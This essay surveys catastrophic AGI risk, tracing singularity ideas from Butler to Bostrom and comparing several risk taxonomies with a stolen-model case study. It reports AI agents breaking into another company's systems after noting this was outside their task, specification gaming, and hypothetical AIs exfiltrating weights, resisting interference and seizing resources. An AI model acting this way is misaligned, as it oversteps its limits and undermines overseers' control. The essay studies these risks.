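# Risks on the road to the technological singularity: the categories of catastrophic AGI risk and how they are argued

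## What the singularity is and why the road to it is thought dangerous

The technological singularity is a supposed point in the future at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. *Introduction to the Technological Singularity* (Armstrong, 2017) shows that writers use the word loosely, sometimes for any period of incomprehensibly rapid technical progress. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, records a narrower use, for one particular cause of such progress, in which machines improve themselves, find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

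Much of the worry about the singularity concerns the road to it. AI systems might act in ways nobody intended. People might use them to kill or to seize power. Competing developers might skip precautions. Humans might also lose influence so slowly that no single step looks like a disaster. All of this could happen before the singularity, or even if it never occurs.

### The basic terms

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not design it for. It need not think the way a person does. A chess program is "narrow" AI, not AGI, however well it plays. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) draws a sharp line between the two but describes this as a simplification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence, a much stronger notion, as an intellect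 that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. One possible cause is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. If the loop dramatically accelerates AI progress, the result is an intelligence explosion. The loop could also run without causing an explosion, for instance if each round of improvement were harder to find than the last.

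Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic risk as a risk of serious harm on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in a wider sense that many writers prefer, of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Ten million deaths would be about one in eight hundred people now alive, so an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe may be far from showing that it could end the species.

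### The idea before 2014

The fear of machines overtaking people predates the computer. Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, at least until they could reproduce on their own. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this proved impossible, human servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, and its evidence is an analogy with evolution, but its concern about dependence on machines is serious, and later authors kept it.

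Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that people had dismissed Butler too easily. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that a machine that acts faster than its makers can follow can escape their control, even if it is no cleverer than they are. To stop a machine in time, people need to be able to turn it off and to know that something is wrong, and they may find out too late.

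In one of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a military machine learns from war games because there are too few real wars to train it. If the rules of the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener did have one observed case: programs that learned to play checkers could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. This supports his claim that designers can lose track of what a learning machine will do, but extending it from checkers to war was conjecture.

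The statistician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's definition implies that the machine could design better machines than people can, but not that an explosion would follow, because each further improvement could still be slow and expensive. Later disputes over takeoff speed are largely about how difficult those improvements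 would be.

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s, but it caught on only with a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023). Vinge built on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and named human extinction as a possible result. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was more hopeful about the singularity and predicted it for 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was reasonable because the early writers had neither a formal framework nor observations to support such large claims.

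In the 2000s, researchers began to describe advanced AI as a rational agent that acts to maximise some goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe superintelligent AI. The institute later turned to studying the dangers of such a system, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a well-known sentence from his 2008 paper on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people are made of atoms it could use for something else. On this view, a powerful AI could be lethal without malice, because it is indifferent to people.

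Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered these arguments and brought them to a wide audience. One of its central claims is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a more intelligent machine is not necessarily kinder. According to Goertzel's (2015) review essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded from this that governments should regulate advanced AI development heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small set of approved researchers.

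### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

Kaj Sotala, a researcher at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to collect arguments about catastrophic AGI risk that were scattered across blog posts, conference papers and books. Sotala (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, called the result the first comprehensive survey of the field and said that he had done the vast majority of the work. MIRI published it as a technical report in 2013, with more than 250 references, saying it was too long for a journal. The journal *Physica Scripta* later published it as an invited comment in its 2015 volume. Bostrom's book came out too late for the survey to cover it properly.

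The survey reappeared in 2017 as two chapters of the book *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*. Sotala describes them in *Academic Papers* as reprints with minor edits. "Risks of the Journey to the Singularity" argues that AGI could be dangerous. "Responses to the Journey to the Singularity" covers proposals for dealing with that danger, which take up most of the survey. The proposals are things society could do, constraints on an AGI from outside, and designs that would make an AGI safe from within.

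The case for danger rests on two separate arguments. In the first, AGIs gain power gradually through the economy. They do more and more jobs better and more cheaply than people, and people come to rely on them, so they become harder to replace even if they stop being obedient. In the second, AGIs gain power suddenly because more efficient software, faster hardware or self-improvement makes them far more numerous or far more intelligent in a short time. A reader who finds the intelligence explosion far-fetched still has to answer the first argument to reject the conclusion.

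Both lines of argument end with very powerful machines, but power alone does not cause harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore need a further premise, that a powerful AGI might not care about what people value. They take the argument about indifference from Yudkowsky and others, and add that human values are so complex that designers may fail to capture them even when they try. This failure is called misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, in a few sentences. They grant that AGIs could give their owners overwhelming military, economic or political power, and then turn to cases in which the owners mean well.

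Sotala and Yampolskiy could point to real events to support the claim that automated systems can do damage before a supervisor has a chance to react. Rapid automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, and automatic defence systems have malfunctioned and killed people. The claims about AGI rested only on arguments, since there was no AGI to observe, and one of the two authors worked for MIRI, which had by then turned to studying the dangers of advanced AI. Their survey is a reliable guide to what people in the field had argued by about 2013, but it does not measure the risk.

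### Why the journey matters

The gradual argument does not require a superintelligence, so the word "journey" in the 2017 titles suits it. Sotala and Yampolskiy count an AGI as powerful if it makes decisions itself, or if it only carries out human decisions but the people in charge cannot do without it. An AGI that handles countless low-level tasks for a company could hold this second kind of power even if nobody thought of it as running the company. Armstrong likewise argues that an AI of roughly human ability could become extremely powerful by several routes, some of which do not need superintelligence. Wiener's point about speed supports the same conclusion with a much weaker assumption, since his machines had no general intelligence.

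The transition may be dangerous for a second reason, which concerns people's decisions more than the machines' goals. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that humanity might be approaching a critical phase in which its future would depend on how it handled radically new technologies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues more specifically that fast progress would force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, for example about new weapons of mass destruction or autocracies that AI makes possible. It also argues that people cannot always leave such decisions to later and wiser AI systems, which would mean that even a perfectly aligned AGI would not make the transition safe.

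Yudkowsky's early writing suggests an objection. His default scenario was that the first AI able to modify itself would quickly gain nearly absolute physical power over the world. The transition would then be so short that almost everything would depend on the state of that one system at the start. This view disagrees about where the danger is concentrated, but it still makes the years before superintelligence important, even more so if people can correct nothing once the takeoff has begun and have to do the work beforehand. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that nearly all AGIs must be safe, or something must prevent the others from doing great damage, a condition they say people often forget.

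It is also hard to say where the road to the singularity begins. When the survey appeared, nearly all AI systems were narrow. In 2023, Burden and colleagues could still describe most of them that way, but language models were a large exception. These models learn to predict the next word in a text and had proved surprisingly general, whereas researchers had often trained earlier ones for a single job, such as translation, and found them poor at anything else. The computing power used to train leading systems had also begun to grow much faster. Estimates reproduced by Burden and colleagues show it doubling about every two years until 2010, every 5.7 months until around 2015 and roughly every 9.9 months after that. These developments do not amount to AGI as Sotala and Yampolskiy define it, but they make the line the two drew for convenience between narrow AI and AGI look more like a gradual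 transition.

### Three scenarios for the takeoff

Sotala and Yampolskiy borrowed three scenarios for how fast AI might progress toward the singularity from *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, a 2007 paper by Bugaj and Goertzel on teaching ethics to machines. Bugaj and Goertzel wanted to know how much time human teachers would have.

In a capped intelligence scenario, hardware or software limits keep every AGI at roughly human level, perhaps somewhat above it. People can then train an AGI through experience and correction, much as they would a child. Bugaj and Goertzel doubted that the cap would hold, because an AGI barred from changing its own code might learn to program and rewrite itself with the tools that people use.

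In a soft takeoff, the system's intelligence has no cap and may reach superintelligence, but it rises slowly enough for people to keep interacting with the system and correcting it. The slow pace may be deliberate or a matter of luck.

In a hard takeoff, the AGI passes an unknown threshold and its intelligence then increases sharply over a period of "a few milliseconds to weeks or months". People have no chance to refine its ethics during that time, and small differences in how it started could decide whether the outcome is wonderful or catastrophic.

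Sotala and Yampolskiy kept the names but changed the third definition. They define a hard takeoff as one that lasts "a few years or less", because even a few years might easily be too short for society to react properly. They also describe it as a rise in power that ends with the AGI in effective control of the world, whereas Bugaj and Goertzel described a rise in intelligence. The longer limit makes sense if the question is whether governments and laboratories can respond in time, since legislation alone can take years. But it also widens the category. If an AGI climbed to superintelligence over two years, with people arguing and adjusting throughout, that would fit Bugaj and Goertzel's description of a soft takeoff, but Sotala and Yampolskiy would call it hard if the AGI ended up in control. Forecasters who use different definitions may therefore give different odds of a "hard takeoff"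 while expecting much the same future.

A takeoff can also change speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a case in which AI advances gradually for ten years, people come to feel safe, and a breakthrough in computer hardware then turns the soft takeoff into a hard one.

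## How the risks have been sorted into categories

Sotala and Yampolskiy's distinction between a gradual and a sudden rise of AGIs helps in arguing that a danger exists, but people who want to prevent a catastrophe need an idea of what would go wrong and who could stop it. Researchers have proposed several classifications for this purpose since 2015, and these can differ even on an accident that has already happened.

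In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, thought the car clearly needed to get better at recognising pedestrians, probably through better programming. They also cited human error by the safety driver, who had not kept his eyes on the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, drew on later investigations, which found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right, better recognition would not have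 saved the victim, and preventing the next crash is partly a job for regulators and courts.

### Sorting by how an AI becomes dangerous

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts systems by when and how they become dangerous. A system can become dangerous before or after deployment, and the cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's environment, or the system itself, as when it rewrites its own code. These two stages and four causes give eight pathways. The deliberate pathways include a programmer sabotaging an unreleased system and a hacker flipping a sign in a released medical AI so that it tries to maximise the number of cancer cases. The environmental pathways are exotic. A cosmic ray might flip the one bit that keeps a system friendly, or somebody might extract an AI from an alien radio signal.

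The earlier survey had largely set misuse aside, but Yampolskiy now argued that deliberately malevolent design was the most important problem in AI safety, because someone who sets out to build a harmful AI can also include every other kind of fault. When somebody has made a system dangerous on purpose, sceptics cannot dismiss the danger, as they often do, by saying that the feared side effects may never appear in a real system. This is a good reason to think that such a system would be the hardest to defend against, but it does not show how likely anyone is to build one capable of a global catastrophe.

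*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy drawn from earlier papers, uses his scheme as the starting point for sorting risks by cause, on the grounds that it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited.

Turchin and Denkenberger sorted the risks by the power of the AI instead of its stage of deployment. "Narrow" AI already plays games and drives cars. "Young" AI has abilities slightly above the human level, improves itself and still has to fight for its survival, while "mature" AI has taken over the Earth. They combined these levels with the kinds of agent that could cause the catastrophe, including people who make errors, terrorists, company owners who accept a small chance of disaster for the sake of profit, AIs with the wrong goals, and many agents locked in an arms race. They also included catastrophes with no agent, such as one that happens because nobody built the AI that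 would have prevented it.

They chose these two dimensions because an AI's power indicates roughly how much time there is to prepare, and the location of agency shows whether prevention should aim at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI. But the levels follow one story, in which a single AI improves itself, escapes its makers and takes over. Anyone who doubts that story will find half the table hard to use. Turchin and Denkenberger also left the relative probability of the risks to future work, so a filled cell in their table means only that someone has thought of that scenario.

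### Intent, accident and pressure

By 2019 it was common to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain that leads to a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their example was the European railways before the First World War. One prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, is that the railways helped to cause the war, without being misused or malfunctioning, because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation.

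Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggested classifying a risk by how much it would have fallen if one person had behaved differently. If it would have fallen a great deal because a criminal lacked the motive or the access, the case looks like misuse. If a more careful engineer would have greatly reduced it, the case looks like an accident. In many situations, though, the risk would stay about the same whichever individual behaved better, which makes the cause structural. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

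They presented structure as a perspective to add to the other two, but later writers often turned it into a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that structural risks could be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, but that this category would have vague boundaries. Almost any accident at a company, for example, has some commercial pressure behind it and so could be counted as structural.

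Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, made competition a separate category. Their four sources of risk are malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (environmental), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). These causes are nearly the same as Yampolskiy's four, but "environment" now refers to rivalry between companies and between states, whereas Yampolskiy wrote about cosmic rays. Hendrycks and colleagues also split up what Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call accidents. Organizational risks include a laboratory with a poor safety culture, which might have a disaster like Chernobyl or Challenger, while rogue AIs include systems that pursue a flawed objective or seek power. The split is sensible because auditing a laboratory's management may do little to solve the technical problem of controlling a system more intelligent than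 its makers.

The most official classification, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), has fewer categories, dividing the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisory panel. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malfunctions as cases where systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, these include both reliability problems and a possible loss of control. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer and an AI that escapes its operators therefore fall into the same category, although the people who work on them may need quite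 different methods. That matters less for a synthesis of evidence than it would for a plan, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also have three categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They class races, accidents and corporate indifference separately as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Whether a race between developers is itself a risk or worsens other risks is partly a matter of wording, but it affects what people count, because a race classed only as an amplifier is never listed as the cause of a catastrophe.

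### Sorting by who is at fault

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a scheme that could not miss anything. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of yes-or-no questions so that every possible failure ends up on some branch. Their tree begins with a harm to society as a whole and works through the responsibility of the people who created the AI:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If there is none, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
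2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If they did not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If they did not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If they foresaw it without intending it, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? Intended harm is Type 5, criminal weaponization, if they were not, and Type 6, state weaponization, if they were.

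Critch and Russell criticised Yampolskiy for assuming that an AI's creators share a single intention. There may be no such intention when many systems with different makers interact, and Type 1 is meant to cover these cases. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms from various companies together drove down the US stock market by over a trillion dollars within minutes. The criticism is largely fair, although Yampolskiy did mention, in one sentence of his discussion of self-improving AI, that a group of AIs might be dangerous even if each of them was safe.

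Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy of AI risks useful if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They point out that a complete taxonomy can still be useless, such as one that sorts all AI risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind grouped risks by the countermeasures they call for, rather than trying to make the categories exhaustive. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the AI to do harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people,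 organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

The scheme defines "knowingly" broadly. Shah and colleagues count an AI as knowing the reason for a harm if the reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. A model that rejects loan applicants because of their minority status is therefore misaligned, even if it has nothing resembling a plan. If a model jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake. Misalignment in this sense covers much more than the hostile or indifferent superintelligence of earlier writing, so a count of "misalignment incidents" could be high without being much evidence about the danger of a takeover.

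The table sets the schemes side by side.

| Scheme | Dividing question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | When did the AI become dangerous, and through what cause? | Before or after deployment; on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, independently |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | How powerful is the AI, and who acts? | Narrow, young or mature AI; human agency, AI agency, the two in relation, many agents, no agency |
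| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Would a change in one agent's behaviour have greatly reduced the risk? | Accident, misuse, structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | What is the proximate cause? | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs |
| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable, and what did they expect and intend? | Diffusion of responsibility, bigger than expected, worse than expected, willful indifference, criminal weaponization, state weaponization |
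| Shah and colleagues | Who, if anyone, is the adversary? | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks |
| Grey and Segerie | Who or what bears primary responsibility? | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Does the harm come from intent, from failure or from wide use? | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks |

### A stolen model

Suppose a laboratory is racing a rival to build the most capable model. Its managers know the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they put off expensive security work to stay ahead. A terrorist group steals the model and uses it to prepare an attack that kills millions. The terrorists, the laboratory and the rival all contributed to the deaths, though the rival did so only by competing.

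Yampolskiy's scheme classes the cause as "on purpose", and the stage depends on when the theft happened. He lists hackers who steal the code of unfinished software under the stage before deployment, and people who give a finished AI harmful orders under the stage after it. The laboratory's negligence does not fit neatly into any category, because his "mistakes" are mainly faults in how an AI works or in the commands people give it, and the laboratory's model worked properly. The scheme also leaves out the race with the rival.

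The same event falls into three of the four categories used by Hendrycks and colleagues. The attack is malicious use. The theft is an organizational risk, because they list models "stolen by malicious actors" among the accidents that a weak safety culture makes more likely. The decision to put off security work belongs to the AI race. The event doesn't fall into the fourth category, rogue AI, because the model did what its users told it to do.

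Critch and Russell's tree classifies the case differently because its questions concern the creators. The laboratory is a unified group that expected a major impact, knew of a substantial risk and did not mean to harm anyone, so the tree puts the stolen model under Type 4, willful indifference. Had the managers never considered biological weapons, the result would have been "worse than expected". Yet the description of Type 5, criminal weaponization, also fits the stolen model. It begins with AI that falls into the hands of people looking to cause trouble, and one of its examples is a delivery drone's software that somebody adapts to carry explosives. The tree assigns every case to some branch, but it can place this one only by ignoring the people who carried out the attack.

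Shah and colleagues would treat the attack as misuse, and they count the theft as misuse too. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can often undo this with a little more training, so protecting the weights is part of preventing misuse. The race would count as a structural risk, which their paper does not cover.

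Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the answer depends on how well the rival guards its model. If the rival guards it well, better security at this one laboratory would have prevented the attack, and the laboratory's managers are the obvious people to blame. If the rival's security is just as lax, the terrorists could have stolen the rival's model instead, and the risk would have been much the same. In that case, the competition that made security seem dispensable needs to change.

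### Overlaps and gaps

Many risks fit more than one category. Yampolskiy conceded that most of the problems he listed could go into several categories, and that he had put each where it was most likely to occur. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and do not cover everything. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the laboratory, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Grey and Segerie mention an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, which found that many did not fit cleanly into any single category. They expect most real risks to involve a mixture of causes.

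Overlap between categories does little harm if they serve as a checklist. A laboratory that reviews its plans under all four of Hendrycks and colleagues' headings will consider theft, weak security and competition with rivals, even if all three contribute to the same catastrophe. But anyone who estimates a probability for each category and adds them up could count that catastrophe three times.

Gaps are more serious, since a risk without a category may get no attention. Negligence is the clearest gap in the old division between misuse and accident. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, placed negligent but unintended catastrophes between the two, and took the post to suggest that they may make up most of the danger. Rohin Shah replied there that "accident" need not excuse anyone. People call the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX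 accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the wording can affect who is blamed. A company that has neglected its security would rather blame a theft on the structure of the industry than on its own carelessness.

Shah and colleagues' scheme has a different gap. It defines both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so it leaves out a developer that wants to do harm and a government that builds an AI to oppress people. Critch and Russell cover both cases with their two types of weaponization. Their tree, though, has no separate branch for a rogue AI with goals of its own, which was the whole subject for many of the writers in the previous section. They discuss alignment under "worse than expected", but a rogue AI could also be Type 2 or Type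 4, depending on what its makers foresaw.

### Several dimensions at once

One response to these problems is to stop looking for the right box. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk by seven properties:

- intent: whether anyone meant to do harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do
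- entity: whether the source is a human, an AI or a combination
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
- linearity: whether the harm follows a direct path or comes from feedback loops and cascading failures
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one, as when mass unemployment leads to political collapse

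Chin applies these properties to six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Chin matches countermeasures to individual properties, so nobody needs a separate plan for each of the 192 possible combinations (three options for entity and two for each of the other properties). For intentional harm, Chin recommends checking who the customers are and strengthening security for models, and for harm involving several agents, mapping how the agents interact.

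The method still depends on judgement. Chin codes the weapons risk as "internalized", which the paper defines as having consequences that stay mainly with those directly involved in the activity, but the victims of a biological attack would be involved only as its targets. If Chin's own coding is debatable, two analysts who apply the scheme independently may well code the same risk differently. A single list of properties is also hard to apply to the stolen model, because the terrorists acted intentionally and the laboratory did not intend any harm.

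Chin's second tool works better for such a case. It breaks a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and maps the steps between them. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent such as a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. An analyst of the stolen model could start the chain earlier, with the rivalry, and continue through the postponed security work, the theft, the preparation of the weapon and its release. Someone could intervene at each step, and no one has to decide which step determines the catastrophe's category. The drawback is that a pathway describes one scenario in detail, while a category can also cover scenarios that nobody has imagined yet.

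### Remedies and the people responsible for them

The choice of category matters most when it determines who has to act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose countering malicious use with better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers. For AI races, they propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For organizational risks, they propose audits, several layers of defence and good information security, and for rogue AIs, technical research. The stolen model would therefore be a problem for public health authorities, legislators, diplomats and the laboratory's security staff, but not for the researchers who try to make AIs obey, since the model did obey.

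Two schemes can label a risk differently and still recommend the same remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues class the theft as an organizational risk, and Shah and colleagues class it as misuse, but both would tell the laboratory to protect its model. They respond differently to the race. Hendrycks and colleagues turn to governments, while Shah and colleagues set the race aside with other structural risks, because these often need new norms or institutions that a single developer can hardly supply. That limit is reasonable for a company's technical plan, but the company's categories would serve a government poorly, since governments are the ones that could act on the race.

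Critch and Russell's two possible answers also call for action by different people. If the case is willful indifference, they would look to regulators, professional codes and outside audits that force a company to face what it is doing. If it is criminal weaponization, they suggest scrambling the program so that it still works but nobody can remove its safety check, though they admit that the rigorous methods for this were too inefficient to be practical in 2023. The technique would also protect only the copies the laboratory had scrambled, so thieves who took the original could still remove the check.

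Reducing one category of risk can increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this drawback, but that many current techniques and their foreseeable improvements plausibly increase the risk of misuse. A laboratory that worked only on misalignment could therefore make its model more dangerous if terrorists stole it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that making systems robust, keeping them under outside control and, above all, good governance are also essential.

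## Accidents: AI that acts in ways nobody intended

A catastrophe through misuse requires someone who wants to cause it, and few people want to kill millions. But any company, army or laboratory that hands work to an AI system could cause a catastrophe by accident, however good its intentions. This is the simplest reason to think the main danger of advanced AI is behaviour that nobody intended. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that as machines become more autonomous, people have fewer chances to step in before something goes wrong and must rely on the machines to choose well. Yudkowsky argued that a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone.

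This case is weakest on severity. Everyday accidents do not kill ten million people, and most end when somebody notices the problem and switches something off. For accidents to be the main danger, there must be a kind of failure that gets worse as systems become more capable and that people cannot easily correct. Many writers on AI risk think misalignment is such a failure.

### Mistakes and careless organisations

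Shah and colleagues define a mistake as harm that an AI causes without knowing it. It happens because the system has a fault, misreads an instruction or lacks information. Mistakes can kill people if the system controls a weapon or a power grid, but better information often fixes them, and the system has no reason to stop its operators from correcting them. More capable systems should also make fewer mistakes.

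A misaligned system may have no such fault. Grey and Segerie describe it as working exactly as programmed while still pursuing the wrong goals. In specification gaming, for instance, a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of a break-in by its own AI agents, describes a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The program learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the course, and making it more capable would only make it better at collecting points.

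Organisations have accidents too, even when each machine does roughly what its designers expected. Hendrycks and colleagues, with disasters like Chernobyl in mind, warn that an AI laboratory might leak a dangerous model by accident or suppress its employees' concerns. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His theory of "normal accidents", which grew out of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, holds that serious accidents are a normal product of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways the operators did not foresee, and tight coupling lets a failure spread before anyone can stop it. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

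If Perrow is right, a good safety culture can make accidents rarer but cannot prevent them all. His theory mostly addresses how often accidents happen, not how bad they can get. People who fear a catastrophe from misaligned AI think the AI might plan around the engineers trying to stop it, which a reactor in a meltdown does not do.

### The argument from misalignment

The argument goes roughly like this:

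1. Human values are complex, and nobody knows how to write all of them into a machine's goals.
2. Human values are also fragile, in the sense that a future which realised most of them and left one out could still be terrible.
3. Whatever goal a system has, it can nearly always pursue that goal better if it has more resources, keeps running and improves itself.
4. A sufficiently capable system that is indifferent to people will therefore take what they need and prevent them from interfering, without hating anyone.

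### Can anyone specify human values?

Part of the argument that human values are complex comes from moral philosophy. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite work by Luke Muehlhauser for the claims that philosophers have found no satisfactory formal statement of human values, and that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable consequences if a superintelligent machine carried it out. For example, a machine that tried to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. Psychology experiments also suggest that people care about more than pleasure and often do not know what they value. Miller, also cited in the survey, compares the problem with drafting laws. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so judges have to fill the gaps with unwritten common sense.

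Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves raise the objection that perhaps a machine only has to respect a small core of human values, since values have differed greatly across cultures and generations and today's will probably change too. Yudkowsky replies that value is fragile. He imagines an AI that gets most human values right but leaves out novelty. It could fill a solar system with minds that only ever repeat one extremely satisfying experience.

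The example shows that a single omission can spoil an outcome, but it involves a machine that can already rearrange a solar system and that pursues its goal to the extreme. If a weaker system neglected novelty, people would get bored, complain and change it. The fragility of value is therefore alarming only when combined with the claims about power further down the list.

In the argument, designers also have to write human values into a goal explicitly. But present-day language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, and ignorance does not seem to explain their worst behaviour so far. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in 2026, many of them wrote that this was outside their task and then did it anyway. An AI can evidently describe a human limit correctly without observing it. Explaining human values to a machine therefore seems less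 of a problem than feared, but getting the machine to act on them remains a worry.

### Goals that almost any agent would share

The third step is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. In Bostrom's version, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), an instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. The stock example is a machine that makes paperclips. It does not value money, electricity or its own survival for their own sake, but it will make more paperclips if it has them.

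Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise an argument that Omohundro and Bostrom based on microeconomics. An agent that violates certain axioms of rational choice has weaknesses that other agents can exploit, so an AGI that understood this and wanted to act efficiently would modify itself to behave more like the rational agent of economic theory. It would tend to copy itself, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would also try to improve itself, even if its designers had not planned for it to do so. Some writers fear that it would pass its misalignment on to later systems.

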